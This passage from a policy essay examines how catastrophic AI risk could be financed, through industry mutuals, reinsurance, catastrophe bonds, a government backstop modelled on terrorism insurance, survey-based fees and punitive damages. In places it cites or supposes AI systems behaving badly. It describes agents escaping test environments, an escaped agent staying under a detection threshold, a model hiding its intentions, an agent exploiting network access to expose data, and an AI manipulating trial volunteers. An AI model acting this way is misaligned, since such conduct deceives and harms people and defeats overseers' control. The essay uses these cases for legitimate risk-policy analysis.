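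Competition law raises a different problem, because a mutual would bring rivals together to set rules for their own industry. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements could be legal under the "rule of reason", which American courts use to weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but he recommends an explicit legal exemption to remove any doubt.

A shared test for dangerous abilities should be fairly easy to defend. Expelling a member is much harder to defend, because if the law required insurance and only the mutual sold it, four developers could vote a fifth out of business. Shipowners' clubs have faced similar questions from the European Commission, which repeatedly examined agreements that restricted how the clubs competed for members. It accepted a revised version in 1999 and closed a later investigation in 2012 without taking action.

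An exemption for AI developers should therefore cover safety rules and incident data, but not prices. It should let the mutual withhold cover from a new model only when its inspectors identify a specific danger, and give the developer a quick appeal to a public regulator.

### Going easy on one another

Developers that judge each other every year have reason to trade favours. If one member votes to excuse a rival's late safety report, it can expect the same treatment when its own report is late. INPO's board consists entirely of power company executives, so a board of industry executives can evidently support firm action, but INPO's executives know the NRC also inspects their plants.

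Companies also notice a departure from normal practice more easily than a danger in the practice itself. If the five developers normally test new models for four weeks, their engineers will notice when one developer tests for only two. They are less likely to object that four weeks is too short, especially if a longer period would delay their own releases.

Trout warns that a single insurer might keep standards low under negligence law, though he thinks it might still raise them if that made its losses more predictable. The warning applies strongly to a mutual, because all its members would pay more if courts held the industry to a higher standard. A legislature could adopt strict liability, and could also require the mutual to publish its safety rules and how often it penalised members.

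### Developers that stay out

Founders who underestimate their risk would see the premium as a subsidy to their rivals, so the mutual could lose the members it most needed to inspect.

Very rich developers may not need the mutual's cover, and some companies may not want to cooperate. xAI is the only major frontier developer outside the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety group, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. A developer in China could compete with the mutual's members without paying premiums or accepting inspections.

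The American government could compel domestic developers to join and could make insurance a condition of selling to American customers. This condition would apply to a foreign company's sales in the United States, but it would not stop people from downloading a model that the company had published on the internet.

### Steps towards a mutual by late 2026

Developers and insurers seem to have no public plan to form such a mutual. The most detailed recent proposal is the July 2026 blueprint by Trout and colleagues, who recommend a non-profit mutual modelled partly on NEIL. They expect ordinary insurers and reinsurers to contribute expertise and some money, but not most of the capital. Contributors to the blueprint include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and several insurers, though their employers did not endorse it.

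By October 2025, OpenAI had discussed setting up a captive to insure itself, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*, a Greek summary of a Financial Times report. If all developers relied on captives, as Google and Microsoft already do for some risks, they would have less reason to form a mutual.

Developers have been more willing to cooperate on safety than on paying for accidents. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had talked with companies including Anthropic and Google about pausing development, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). That summer Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that developers would fund and the US government would back. The body would test frontier models for dangerous abilities before release. Testing would be voluntary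 at first, and most of the board would be independent experts. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan.

Such a body could do for AI some of what INPO does for nuclear power, but developers with poor test results would not have to pay more for insurance. A mutual could charge them more by basing its premiums on those results, and it could start selling policies before it had hired a full team of inspectors.

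## Raising money from reinsurers and catastrophe bonds

An AI disaster could leave a mutual's members short of money just when they had to pay for it. Like other insurers, a mutual can pass some of its losses to outsiders by buying reinsurance or selling catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a defined disaster occurs.

### A share or a layer

A reinsurer can take a fixed share of an insurer's premiums and pay the same share of every claim. Or it can cover a layer, paying only the part of a loss above an agreed amount, called the attachment point, up to a limit.

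Suppose a frontier developer wants a $500 million policy, but an insurer is willing to risk only $100 million on the developer. The insurer can sell the policy if a reinsurer pays either 80 percent of every claim or up to $400 million of losses above the first $100 million.

| Claim | With an 80 percent share | With a $400 million layer |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Insurer pays $10 million, reinsurer $40 million | Insurer pays all $50 million |
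| $500 million | Insurer pays $100 million, reinsurer $400 million | Insurer pays $100 million, reinsurer $400 million |

Whether the insurer keeps a fifth of each claim or only the first $100 million, reinsurance lets it sell five times as much cover but gives it less reason to inspect the developer. If an inspection would cut average claims by $5 million a year, an insurer that keeps a fifth of each claim saves only $1 million. An insurer that keeps the first $100 million pays small claims in full, but saves nothing by preventing a $100 million accident from becoming a $500 million one. The reinsurer would pay the extra $400 million, but it usually sees the developer only through the insurer's reports.

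If AI cover is still scarce, the reason must be the risk, because reinsurers have plenty of capital. They had nearly $650 billion at the end of March 2026, according to figures from the broker Aon in cash.ch's *Rückversicherer versuchen Preisverfall zu begrenzen*, a Swiss report on the industry's annual meeting in Monte Carlo. Catastrophe bonds and similar investments brought the total to a record $790 billion. Because so much capital was available, the three largest European reinsurers had to cut their prices by about 5 percent in 2026.

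Suppose a reinsurer sells a $100 million layer to each of 40 insurers for $5 million a year, collecting $200 million in annual premiums. If the layers cover storms, the reinsurer can limit how many it sells in Florida, so one hurricane will reach only a few of them. If they cover businesses that all use the same AI model, one fault could use up all 40 layers and cost $4 billion, or 20 years of premiums. The reinsurer could set a limit for each model as it does for each region, but only if insurers tracked which models their customers use.

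Until they do, a reinsurer can protect itself by raising the attachment point, capping what it pays for any one event, or excluding failures that begin at a model provider. In *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control*, S&P Global Ratings expects reinsurers, despite competition, to remain more careful about accumulation than when prices were last this low, and notes that attachment points have held up better than prices.

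Better models could persuade reinsurers to offer more cover. Beazley, Gallagher Re and Munich Re have extended their shared model of malware attacks to include companies that lose income because a supplier has failed, according to Moneycab's *Beazley, Gallagher Re und Munich Re erweitern Modell zur Bewertung von Cyberrisiken* (December 2026). Anyone can use the model and enter their own assumptions. The three companies found that the same failure can cost insurers very different amounts depending on how each policy defines lost income. Anyone modelling AI failures would face the same difficulty, with even fewer past events to draw on.

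### A catastrophe bond, step by step

1. The sponsor, normally an insurer or reinsurer, arranges for a special-purpose company to issue the bond. The company has no other business that could fail.
2. Investors buy the bond. The company keeps their money, the collateral, in safe assets such as government debt.
3. The sponsor pays the company a premium. The company adds the interest on the collateral and pays both to investors as a coupon.
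4. The contract defines a trigger. If it occurs, the company pays some or all of the collateral to the sponsor, and investors lose that amount.
5. If the trigger does not occur before the bond ends, often after three years, investors get their money back.

Suppose a bond raises $500 million and has a 2 percent chance each year of losing all of it. Investors lose an average of $10 million a year. If they want four times that, the sponsor has to pay them $40 million a year above the risk-free rate. If the collateral earns 4 percent, or $20 million a year, the total coupon is $60 million.

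The bond has a 94 percent chance of lasting three years without a loss. If it does, investors collect $120 million from the sponsor, plus the interest, and get back their $500 million. Their average profit above the risk-free rate is about $30 million a year, or 6 percent of the money at risk, the same return the insurer's investors wanted in the earlier pricing example. The sponsor's payment of $40 million a year is 8 percent of the cover, in the middle of the 6 to 10 percent that insurers mentioned to Trout.

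A catastrophe bond spreads the loss more widely, though it isn't cheap. A $500 million claim could cripple a mid-sized insurer, whereas 100 investment funds sharing it equally would lose $5 million each. The money for victims is also set aside in a separate company, so it would still be there if a reinsurer or a rival developer failed after a disaster. The collateral itself has to be safe, though. Four catastrophe bonds got into trouble in 2008 because they relied on Lehman Brothers to guarantee the value of their collateral.

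Full collateral is safe but expensive because every dollar promised must be set aside. The insurer with 100 unrelated $1 billion policies in the earlier example needed only about $3 billion of capital, but 100 separate bonds would need $100 billion. Brad Adderley of the law firm Appleby, discussing data centres in Mondaq's *Commingling Of Risks* (2026), says reinsurers can take on more risk than bond investors because they don't have to hold full collateral. Investors offset some of the extra cost by holding many bonds, which lets them accept a lower return on each.

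By late November 2026 the catastrophe bond market had $67.6 billion of bonds outstanding and had issued $22 billion that year, according to the trade publication Artemis' running count, *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer* (2026). The outstanding total is less than the direct damage in the $100 billion AI catastrophe that Trout and colleagues describe. Each bond's collateral is reserved for the hurricane, earthquake or cyberattack it covers, so anyone who wanted to cover AI would have to raise new money.

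### What cyber bonds cost

The nearest precedent is the cyber catastrophe bond. In January 2023, the London insurer Beazley sold what it called the first one, according to Insurance Business' *Beazley adds $300m cyber cat bond as ILS strategy deepens*. That year AXIS sold a $75 million bond under Rule 144A, which lets large American institutions trade securities not registered for public sale. Such bonds provided $785 million of cyber cover at the end of 2024 and $1.235 billion a year later, according to figures from the rating agency AM Best in Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*.

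Beazley's $300 million bond of December 2025 was the largest cyber catastrophe bond up to then. According to Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* (2025), it has three classes and repays Beazley for a share of its losses from a single cyber event. Chubb sold a $150 million bond at about the same time, the first cyber catastrophe bond to cover a whole year's losses added together. The table compares the bonds by their spread, the yearly payment above the risk-free rate.

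| Bond | Losses it covers | Size | Expected loss per year | Spread | Spread divided by expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beazley, Class C | $500 million to $600 million | $60 million | 2.05% | 10.5% | 5.1 |
| Beazley, Class B | $600 million to $1 billion | $100 million | 1.31% | 9% | 6.9 |
| Beazley, Class A | $1 billion to $1.4 billion | $140 million | 0.82% | 7% | 8.5 |
| Chubb | A year's total | $150 million | About 1.6% | 8.5% | 5.4 |

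Suppose one attack costs Beazley $700 million. Class C investors lose their whole $60 million because the loss exceeds the top of their layer. Class B investors lose $25 million because the loss uses up a quarter of their layer, and Class A investors lose nothing. Beazley collects $85 million. The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 cost all insurers together no more than $1.5 billion, so Beazley's share was presumably far below the $500 million at which these bonds start to pay.

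Class C has almost the same expected loss as the $500 million bond in the example. At Class C's multiple of 5.1 times expected loss, that bond would cost its sponsor about $51 million a year, not $40 million. Bonds on natural disasters averaged only 2.97 times expected loss in 2025. Cyber bonds have been getting cheaper since 2024, when Beazley paid 10.5 to 11.3 times expected loss, but AM Best doubts that the extra charge for novelty has disappeared.

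The classes also show that investors want more per dollar of expected loss when the loss is rarer. Safepoint (2026), an American home insurer, described one hurricane bond as relatively remote from risk, but it still had a spread of 3.25 percent. If investors wanted the same spread on a bond covering an AI disaster with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance, the sponsor would pay more than 30 times the expected loss.

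The bond repays Beazley only for what it owes its customers, so the exclusions in those customers' policies also protect the bond's investors. The investors might lose nothing from an attack that counted as war, or from one that stopped businesses working only by cutting off their electricity. Some cyber insurers are discussing an exclusion for events in which one AI model causes losses at many organisations. If Beazley adopted it, the bond would cover less too, even if its trigger stayed the same.

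Cyber bonds are still a minor source of money. Trout and colleagues put them at roughly 0.5 percent of the cyber insurance market, and AM Best expects only modest growth while ordinary reinsurance is plentiful. In November 2026, Beazley sought at least $200 million from its fifth PoleStar Re bond (Evans, 2026, *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond*).

### The proposal for AI bonds

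Gabriel Weil, who also favours compulsory insurance, and Daniel Reti, who runs a start-up that measures AI risk, have proposed catastrophe bonds for AI. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026), an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers, they suggest that developers sponsor the bonds themselves, without an insurer in between.

They assume an expected loss of 2 percent a year. Investors would receive that 2 percent plus four to six times as much again, for a total of 10 to 14 percent. This is five to seven times expected loss, the measure used in the table above, and is in line with cyber bonds. They suppose that five developers would each pay about $10 million a year, and that the combined $50 million could support $350 million to $500 million of collateral. They think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

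The price is plausible, although the assumed 2 percent annual chance of a total loss is a guess. Beazley's figures came from a modelling firm that had studied its portfolio, and nobody has a comparable model for AI. The high coupon gives investors some protection if the guess is too low. It is 10 percent a year above the risk-free rate, so they would break even if the true chance were 10 percent, five times the guess.

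The estimate of what developers would pay looks too low. $10 million is only 0.015 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $65 billion. Even a $5 billion bond would cost five developers only $100 million to $140 million each. Finding investors for it would be harder than paying for it, because it would be about four times as large as all the cyber bonds outstanding at the end of 2025 combined.

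A $500 million bond is also small relative to the possible losses. It would add 25% to the $2 billion policy that Trout suggests for a single developer, and would pay 0.5% of a $100 billion loss. If all five developers shared it, one accident could leave the other four with no cover until someone sold a new bond.

Reti and Weil suggest that regulators could make a minimum amount of bond cover a condition of a licence to develop frontier AI. The regulator would then also have to write the trigger, because a developer that could choose its own would prefer one that hardly ever occurred. A $500 million bond with a 2 percent annual chance of paying out costs $50 million a year if it is priced at five times expected loss. With a rarer trigger, priced at the 3.25 percent spread on Safepoint's hurricane bond, the developer would meet the same requirement for about $16 million a year.

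### When a disaster doesn't trigger the bond

The difference between what a trigger measures and what people actually lose is called basis risk. Every kind of trigger has some.

| Trigger | Pays when | Main advantage | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual losses | The sponsor's own claims pass a set amount | Closely follows what the sponsor owes | Exclusions apply, or courts take years |
| Industry losses | All insurers' claims from an event pass a set amount | Nobody has to examine one company's claims | Much of the damage is uninsured |
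| Measured event | An instrument or log records something, such as a long cloud outage | Fast | The disaster happens another way |

If an AI-assisted attack shuts down part of the power grid and victims sue the developer, a bond that covers **actual losses** pays only once the developer or its insurer owes money. Lawyers could argue for years over who caused the damage. The last lawsuit over Three Mile Island ended 24 years after the accident, while catastrophe bonds usually last about three years. A contract can allow the collateral to be held longer while claims develop, but investors dislike having their money tied up. If the developer wins because the victims can't prove carelessness, the investors get all their money back.

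Investors have had similar trouble with ordinary liability insurance. In 2025, Adderley worked on four or five funds designed to let investors share in portfolios of liability policies, but only two reached the market. He blames the time such funds take to arrange and uncertainty about the largest losses.

**Industry losses.** Suppose a bond pays if one AI-related event costs insurers more than $10 billion. In the earlier case of the flawed coding model, companies lost $60 billion, but insurers would pay only $7.8 billion of that if the developer had a $300 million insurance tower, so the bond would pay nothing.

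Someone also has to decide which claims belong in the total. Reuters describes a company that gives an agent access to its network to fix weaknesses, but the agent exploits one and exposes sensitive data. Because there was no outside attacker, one insurer might record a cyber claim while another might reject it. Reti and Weil add that this kind of trigger spreads the cost of one developer's failure across the industry, which could weaken each developer's reason to be careful.

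Reti and Weil's example of a measured event that could trigger a bond payout is an AI gaining access, on its own, to resources above a certain threshold. A criminal who steals a model and uses it to attack hospitals would not set off this trigger, because a human is in charge. An escaped agent might not set it off either, if it stayed below the threshold on each of a thousand servers. A cloud outage is easier to measure, and a privately sold bond covered that risk in early 2026, according to Artemis (2026). But a bond triggered by an outage would not pay if a model gave disastrous answers while the servers worked normally.

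A bond with a measured trigger can also pay out when nobody has lost anything. If the trigger had been escape from a test environment, the apparently harmless escapes of 2026 could have cost investors $500 million, and the developer would have received the money without having any victims to compensate. The payout would also depend on logs that the developer controls, so the developer could gain or lose a large sum depending on what they recorded.

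Reti and Weil suggest combining two triggers. A measured event would move the collateral into escrow, and a court's finding of liability would release it to the victims. This would prevent payouts for false alarms, since no court would award damages for a harmless escape. But victims would be paid only if both triggers were met, so they would get nothing in any case that either trigger alone would miss.

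Readers of the essay raised further problems, such as how a trigger would treat models from several developers acting together, or a person who willingly helps an AI. A contract can provide for such cases by naming an expert panel to decide them. But this would not resolve one reader's objection that the worst catastrophes people fear might leave no courts to rule and no industry to count its losses.

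### Would an AI disaster sink the investors' shares too?

Investors like hurricane bonds partly because a hurricane rarely moves the stock market. Pension funds can therefore earn the coupon without adding to the risk from their shares. An AI disaster large enough to trigger a bond would probably lower the value of AI companies, as Reti and Weil acknowledge.

The effect could reach well beyond specialist funds. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that AI-related companies produced roughly three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, after ChatGPT launched. An investor who owns that index already has a large bet on AI going well. If a dollar is worth twice as much to that investor in a crash as in a normal year, they would treat the $10 million expected loss on the $500 million bond as if it were $20 million. The sponsor would have to pay about $10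 million more a year to attract such investors.

The correlation is weaker for smaller losses. If an agent working for a payments company causes $500 million of damage, share prices may barely move. The effect of AI losses on share prices is also stronger than the reverse. Technology shares could halve because of disappointing profits without triggering a payout on any AI bond.

Reti and Weil see an opportunity for investors to buy the bonds and bet against technology shares. Suppose a fund holds $10 million of the bond at a 10 percent spread and also sells $20 million of borrowed technology shares, hoping to buy them back for less. If a disaster wipes out the bond and cuts the shares by 30 percent, the fund loses $10 million on the bond and gains $6 million on the shares. But if the shares rise by 10 percent in an ordinary year, the fund loses $2 million on them, twice what it earns from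 the spread. Options would limit that loss, but the fund would have to buy new ones regularly. Hedging may suit a few hedge funds, but it won't make AI bonds as attractive as hurricane bonds.

For victims, the correlation is an argument in favour of bonds, because collateral in government debt keeps its value when developers' shares collapse.

### Do investors make developers safer?

Reti and Weil want each developer's coupon to include a surcharge based on a Catastrophic Risk Index, a public score drawn from independent safety tests and audits. Developers would have to disclose enough for investors to judge the risk themselves. If nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that would suggest the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed.

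Some evidence suggests that insurers can raise money more cheaply by disclosing more to investors. AM Best thinks the multiples on cyber bonds may have fallen partly because Beazley and Chubb told investors more about their portfolios and how they model them. But explaining to investors what they have insured does not in itself make the insurers' customers safer. A bond might also fail to sell because investors found its trigger confusing, so a failed sale alone is weak evidence of danger.

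A market price would still be useful to a regulator. If a bond's price dropped sharply after a developer announced a new model, the regulator would know that investors had become worried. But the developer would keep paying the same coupon for the bond's full three years, however much its models changed.

The surcharge is meant to fix this, but it would have to be large. If a developer sponsors $100 million of the cover and a bad score raises its coupon from 10 to 14 percent, the penalty is $4 million a year, or about half an hour's revenue for a company with annual revenue of $65 billion. The index also needs inspectors whom developers can't influence. The essay compares the index to a credit rating, but Weil's later article cites the rating agencies as a cautionary example.

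Bondholders are badly placed to inspect the developer. They normally have no right to enter its offices or demand changes. If 50 funds each held $10 million of the example bond, each would earn $800,000 a year above the risk-free rate. None would spend $2 million examining the developer, especially when the other 49 would share the benefit. Trout and colleagues likewise argue that outsiders know too little about frontier developers for the bond market to discover the risk cheaply, and that bonds can't replace standards, underwriting and audits.

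A few bonds already pay for safety work, but they are new. In 2025 an insurer in North Carolina sold a storm bond whose investors give up 0.35 percent in interest when losses stay low, and the money helps homeowners strengthen their roofs. GARP (2025), an association of risk managers, called it the first of its kind after several failed attempts. On a $500 million AI bond, the same feature would raise $1.75 million a year. That could pay for most of a $2 million inspection, though someone would still need the right to inspect.

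An insurer or a mutual would therefore make a better sponsor than the developer. It could inspect the developer under its own policy, keep the first $100 million of each loss and a fifth of the layer above, and pass only the rest to investors. The investors would then depend on the sponsor's inspectors, much as the buyers of Beazley's bonds depend on Beazley's underwriters.

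## Deciding who bears losses above private capacity

When a loss exceeds the combined total of the insurance, the bonds and the developer's own assets, the victims bear the rest unless the government pays. The government probably would pay something after a large disaster. Trout argued in 2024 that a government can't credibly promise to refuse relief to victims or to let a critical industry collapse. Trout and colleagues add that spending on AI has become a main driver of American economic growth, so the government would be reluctant to let a leading developer fail.

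Developers know this too. If they expect a rescue, they have less reason to prevent the accidents that would require one, which Trout calls charity hazard. In the earlier example, an emergency shutdown plan that kept losses from growing past $20 billion was worth $19 million a year to a developer with $131.7 billion. If its founders expect the government to step in once the company has lost $50 billion, the plan is worth only $9 million a year to them, although it would still prevent $39 million of harm.

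Government relief for victims weakens incentives less than rescuing the developer does, provided the government then recovers the money from the developer. A legislature could announce in advance that it will help victims and that any rescue will wipe out the developer's shareholders first. Investors might not believe the second promise, because a government in a crisis may care most about keeping the developer's models running. Alternatively, the legislature could accept that the public will pay for some disasters and settle beforehand what developers owe in return.

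### How the terrorism programme shares losses

The United States has had a government backstop for terrorism insurance since 2002. Reinsurers had paid about two-thirds of the insured losses from the September 11 attacks, and both reinsurers and insurers then began to exclude terrorism. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act required insurers to offer the cover again with most kinds of commercial property and liability policy, and committed the government to sharing the largest losses. Customers may decline the cover, and the Act doesn't set its price.

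U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) gives the terms:

1. The Treasury secretary certifies an attack as terrorism. It must have caused at least $5 million in insurance losses.
2. The industry's losses from certified attacks in that year must pass a trigger of $200 million.
3. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums from the kinds of policy that the Act covers.
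4. Above the deductible, the government pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses and the insurer pays 20 percent.
5. Once the year's insured losses reach $100 billion, neither the government nor the insurers owe any more.

Suppose an insurer collected $5 billion in these premiums last year and owes $3 billion after a certified attack. It pays the first $1 billion and a fifth of the remaining $2 billion, or $1.4 billion in all. The government pays $1.6 billion.

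The Treasury then has to recover some of its money, a process called recoupment. When the industry's total losses stay below a threshold set by law, the Treasury must recover much or all of what it spent through surcharges on future commercial insurance premiums. Above the threshold, it may choose to recover more (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). Recoupment protects taxpayers but does little for safety, because the surcharge falls on hotels and factories that had nothing to do with the attack.

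Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection, and it weakens their incentive to prevent losses. If the insurer in the example had persuaded its customers to take precautions that cut the $3 billion loss to $2 billion, it would have saved only $200 million. Taxpayers or the businesses that pay the surcharge would have saved the other $800 million. Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made policyholders or insurers less careful.

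The programme revived the market for terrorism insurance. Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* says cover became widely available and largely affordable after the Act. Insurers other than captives earned about $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums between 2003 and 2025. But Mike Flood, the congressman who sponsored the latest extension, says the programme has never had a claim, according to Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism* (2026). The loss-sharing is therefore untested, and the programme's record is mainly evidence that a promise to share losses can persuade insurers to sell cover.

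Congress meant the federal terrorism insurance programme to last three years. It has extended it four times, most recently to the end of 2027, and the Congressional Research Service sees little progress towards a private replacement. The House voted in June 2026 to continue it through 2034, and the Senate passed its own bill by unanimous consent on September 28 (Hemenway (2026), *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). Both bills would add seven years, but they set different thresholds (Rosanes (2026), *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). An expiry date in an AI law might also be extended repeatedly. A schedule that raises the private share over time would be a better safeguard. Congress has partly achieved this shift in terrorism insurance, where changes at each renewal and the growth of premiums have together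 reduced the government's exposure.

The terrorism programme would cover few AI disasters. It applies only to attacks meant to coerce the public or the government. An AI-assisted attack on the power grid could qualify if its purpose was to force a change in policy. An agent escaping from a test would not qualify, nor would a gang using a model to steal money. The programme includes many cyber policies but excludes professional liability, so much of a developer's errors and omissions cover might fall outside it even after a certified attack.

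### Calls for an AI backstop in 2026

Some people in the industry want the American government to provide a liability backstop for AI, according to Hindustan Times. The article doesn't name them or describe the terms they want, which matter more than the general idea of a backstop.

Trout and colleagues made the more detailed case in July. They would have private insurers and the industry pay first and the government pay only the excess, as many people expect it to do for nuclear power. Developers would value the government's promise, so it could demand something in exchange, such as premiums, better security or more openness. It could also run classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons, which no private evaluator could do, and give insurers summary scores.

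*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, published in January 2026, warns that state-backed compensation could leave the public bearing the losses while developers keep the profits, and might lead to a race to the bottom in AI regulation. It finds that few scholars support schemes funded entirely by the state, except where the government takes part in the risky activity or benefits from it directly. On that reasoning, a government that deploys a model in its own agencies should pay for more of the resulting harm than one that only licenses its sale.

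A backstop also has to start above what the developer can pay. If the government covered losses above $20 billion without charge, a developer rich enough to pay more would have no financial reason to prevent larger losses, as with the $20 billion liability cap discussed earlier. The government could still pay victims quickly for losses below the developer's limit, as long as it recovered the money from the developer afterwards and bore only what the developer couldn't pay.

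Carpenter and colleagues would borrow a different part of the terrorism programme, the annual exercise in which the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and requires all but the smallest insurers to estimate what they would owe. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, produced total losses of more than $240 billion. Even if insurance covered all of that, the $100 billion cap would leave at least $140 billion unpaid.

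They propose the same exercise for AI disasters. It would be cheap, since the whole terrorism programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run, and it would force insurers to add up their silent cover. But it would show only what a scenario would cost, not how likely it is, and a government that wants to charge for its promise needs to know both.

### Charging for danger in advance

In 2024, Trout proposed a way to supply the second number. The government would insure developers directly against disasters too large for private insurers. Every developer above a threshold of computing power would have to take part and pay a fee for each training run. Officials would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and experts, including the developers, would estimate the odds in a yearly survey.

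Suppose officials estimate that an engineered pandemic would cause $10 trillion in harm, and the survey estimate is a 1-in-100,000 chance that a training run of a certain size leads to one. The fee for that danger would be $100 million, or $1 billion if the chance were 1 in 10,000.

The fee works like a Pigouvian tax. Developers pay it before training, so they have a reason to avoid danger even if the government could not compensate the victims. Liability insurance does not give them this incentive for losses above the policy's limit.

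#### Paying experts to be honest

Experts have little reason to think hard about a survey, and developers have a reason to lie. Trout would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer. Respondents earn more for answers that are more common than people predicted.

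Suppose 100 experts say whether they think the chance of a pandemic is above 1 in 100,000. Forty say yes, although the group had predicted that only 20 would. An answer earns points if it is more common than predicted and loses points if it is less common, so each expert who said yes scores ln(40/20), or 0.69, and each who said no scores ln(60/80), or −0.29. The method also scores the experts' predictions.

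This favours honesty because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high will expect more yes answers than the others do, and so will think that yes, the honest answer, is the one the group has underestimated. This works only if respondents expect most of the others to be honest too.

A developer might still gain more from a lower fee than from the survey payment. Trout suggests making the payments much larger, or ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. Under the second rule, developers could all save money by agreeing to understate the danger, but each could do better by breaking the agreement and raising its rivals' fees. He also proposes heavy fines for collusion. Even with these fines, a developer could exaggerate the danger of models like its rivals'. To limit the effect, Trout would make most of the respondents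 independent experts.

#### Where the price could go wrong

The survey compares experts' answers only with one another, not with actual outcomes, so it can't correct a mistake that most of them share. Insurers and the American government once appeared to disagree by a factor of 50 about how often reactors would melt down, even though people already had years of experience with reactors. An error that large would turn a $100 million fee into a $5 billion one, or the reverse.

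The fee may also reward developers for training smaller models rather than for adding safeguards. Trout criticises the government's old nuclear fees because they depended on a plant's maximum power, so an owner could lower them only by building a smaller plant. Yet he recommends a fee based on effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A developer could lower that fee by training a smaller model, but not by protecting the model's weights against theft. For the fee to reflect such precautions, the survey would need questions about particular safeguards, and someone would have to check that each developer had them.

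Trout recommends spending much of the money on safety research, using a matching formula called Quadratic Financing. Developers contribute to the projects they want, and the government raises each project's total to the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If five developers each give $1 million, the project gets $25 million, of which the government pays $20 million. If one developer alone gives $5 million, the government adds nothing. The formula favours research that helps everyone, but it also rewards a developer that secretly splits its contribution among five research groups. Money spent on research also can't go to victims, so taxpayers would still have to pay all the promised compensation after a disaster.

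An industry fund would keep the money for claims. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) proposed separate guarantee funds for each sector, paid for only by AI companies, with riskier companies contributing more. But it assumed that a crisis large enough to empty such a fund was very unlikely. That assumption may hold for delivery robots, but a fund for frontier developers would need government backing or would leave victims unpaid after a catastrophe.

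### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes charging developers punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals a larger danger. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and, unable to recruit enough volunteers honestly, manipulates people into joining. If some suffer terrible side effects, the developer would compensate them and also pay punitive damages, because a more cunning system with the same fault might have behaved well until it could do far more harm.

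Suppose an accident like this does $100 million of harm, and that similar conduct leads to a $2 trillion catastrophe once for every 1,000 such accidents. The expected uninsurable loss is then $2 billion per accident, so the damages should total $2.1 billion. If a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of such an accident, a safeguard that halves the chance saves it, on average, $500,000 a year under ordinary damages and $10.5 million a year under Weil's rule.

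American courts would probably refuse to award that much. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, and the multiple in the example is 20. At nine times, the developer would pay $1 billion in all, less than half of what the example requires. In 1993 the Court upheld an award more than 500 times the ordinary damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim much more. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it explained that the potential harm had to be to the person suing, and that a jury may not punish a company for injuring strangers. Almost all of the $2 billion in the example is potential harm to strangers.

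Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Trout thinks Weil's rule would require a major change across tort law. A legislature could instead make the developer pay a fine to the state, which would avoid giving a few trial volunteers $2 billion. But the Constitution forbids excessive fines, so the law would need a clear method for estimating the danger.

Whatever it is called, the payment depends on an estimate of how many warning accidents to expect for each catastrophe. Weil says the method works for losses up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 warnings per catastrophe, but only up to ten times if there are ten. With Trout's ceiling of $20 billion for one company's cover, those limits are $20 trillion and $200 billion. In the example, ten warnings would mean punitive damages of $200 billion for each accident, more than Anthropic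 held in cash and short-term investments. Trout expects juries' estimates to vary so much that developers may find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety work.

Developers could also avoid the estimate by settling. If a victim with $100 million of losses could win $2.1 billion in court but fears losing the case, both sides might accept $500 million and keep the facts private. To prevent this, a law would have to let a public agency pursue its own claim after a private settlement.

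Some dangerous conduct never produces a lawsuit. The agents that escaped from test environments in 2026 caused no reported damage, so no victim could have sued over the danger they revealed. A model that hides its intentions until it can succeed might give no warning. Weil accepts that his method would fail if warnings were rare, and says governments might then need to approve models before release, as they do with new drugs.

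#### Should insurers pay?

Many American states let a company insure itself against punitive damages, but California and New York don't, on the grounds that the wrongdoer should feel the punishment.

A ban on insuring the $2 billion charge makes sense when the developer is rich enough to pay it. A start-up with $1 billion would go bankrupt after paying less than half of the $2.1 billion it owed, so the rest would give it no reason to be more careful. If an insurer could cover the whole amount, it would have $2.1 billion at stake in an accident that did only $100 million of harm, and would have reason to inspect for faults that might lead to something worse. Weil's rule would then give insurers a reason to help prevent some of the losses that are too large to insure.

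But to set a premium, the insurer would also have to predict a jury's guess about a catastrophe that has never happened. Trout and colleagues point out that scholars disagree about whether to expand punitive damages or limit them so that insurers will offer cover. A legislature could compromise by fixing the charge for each kind of near miss in advance and letting only smaller developers insure against that charge.

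### When no payment is possible

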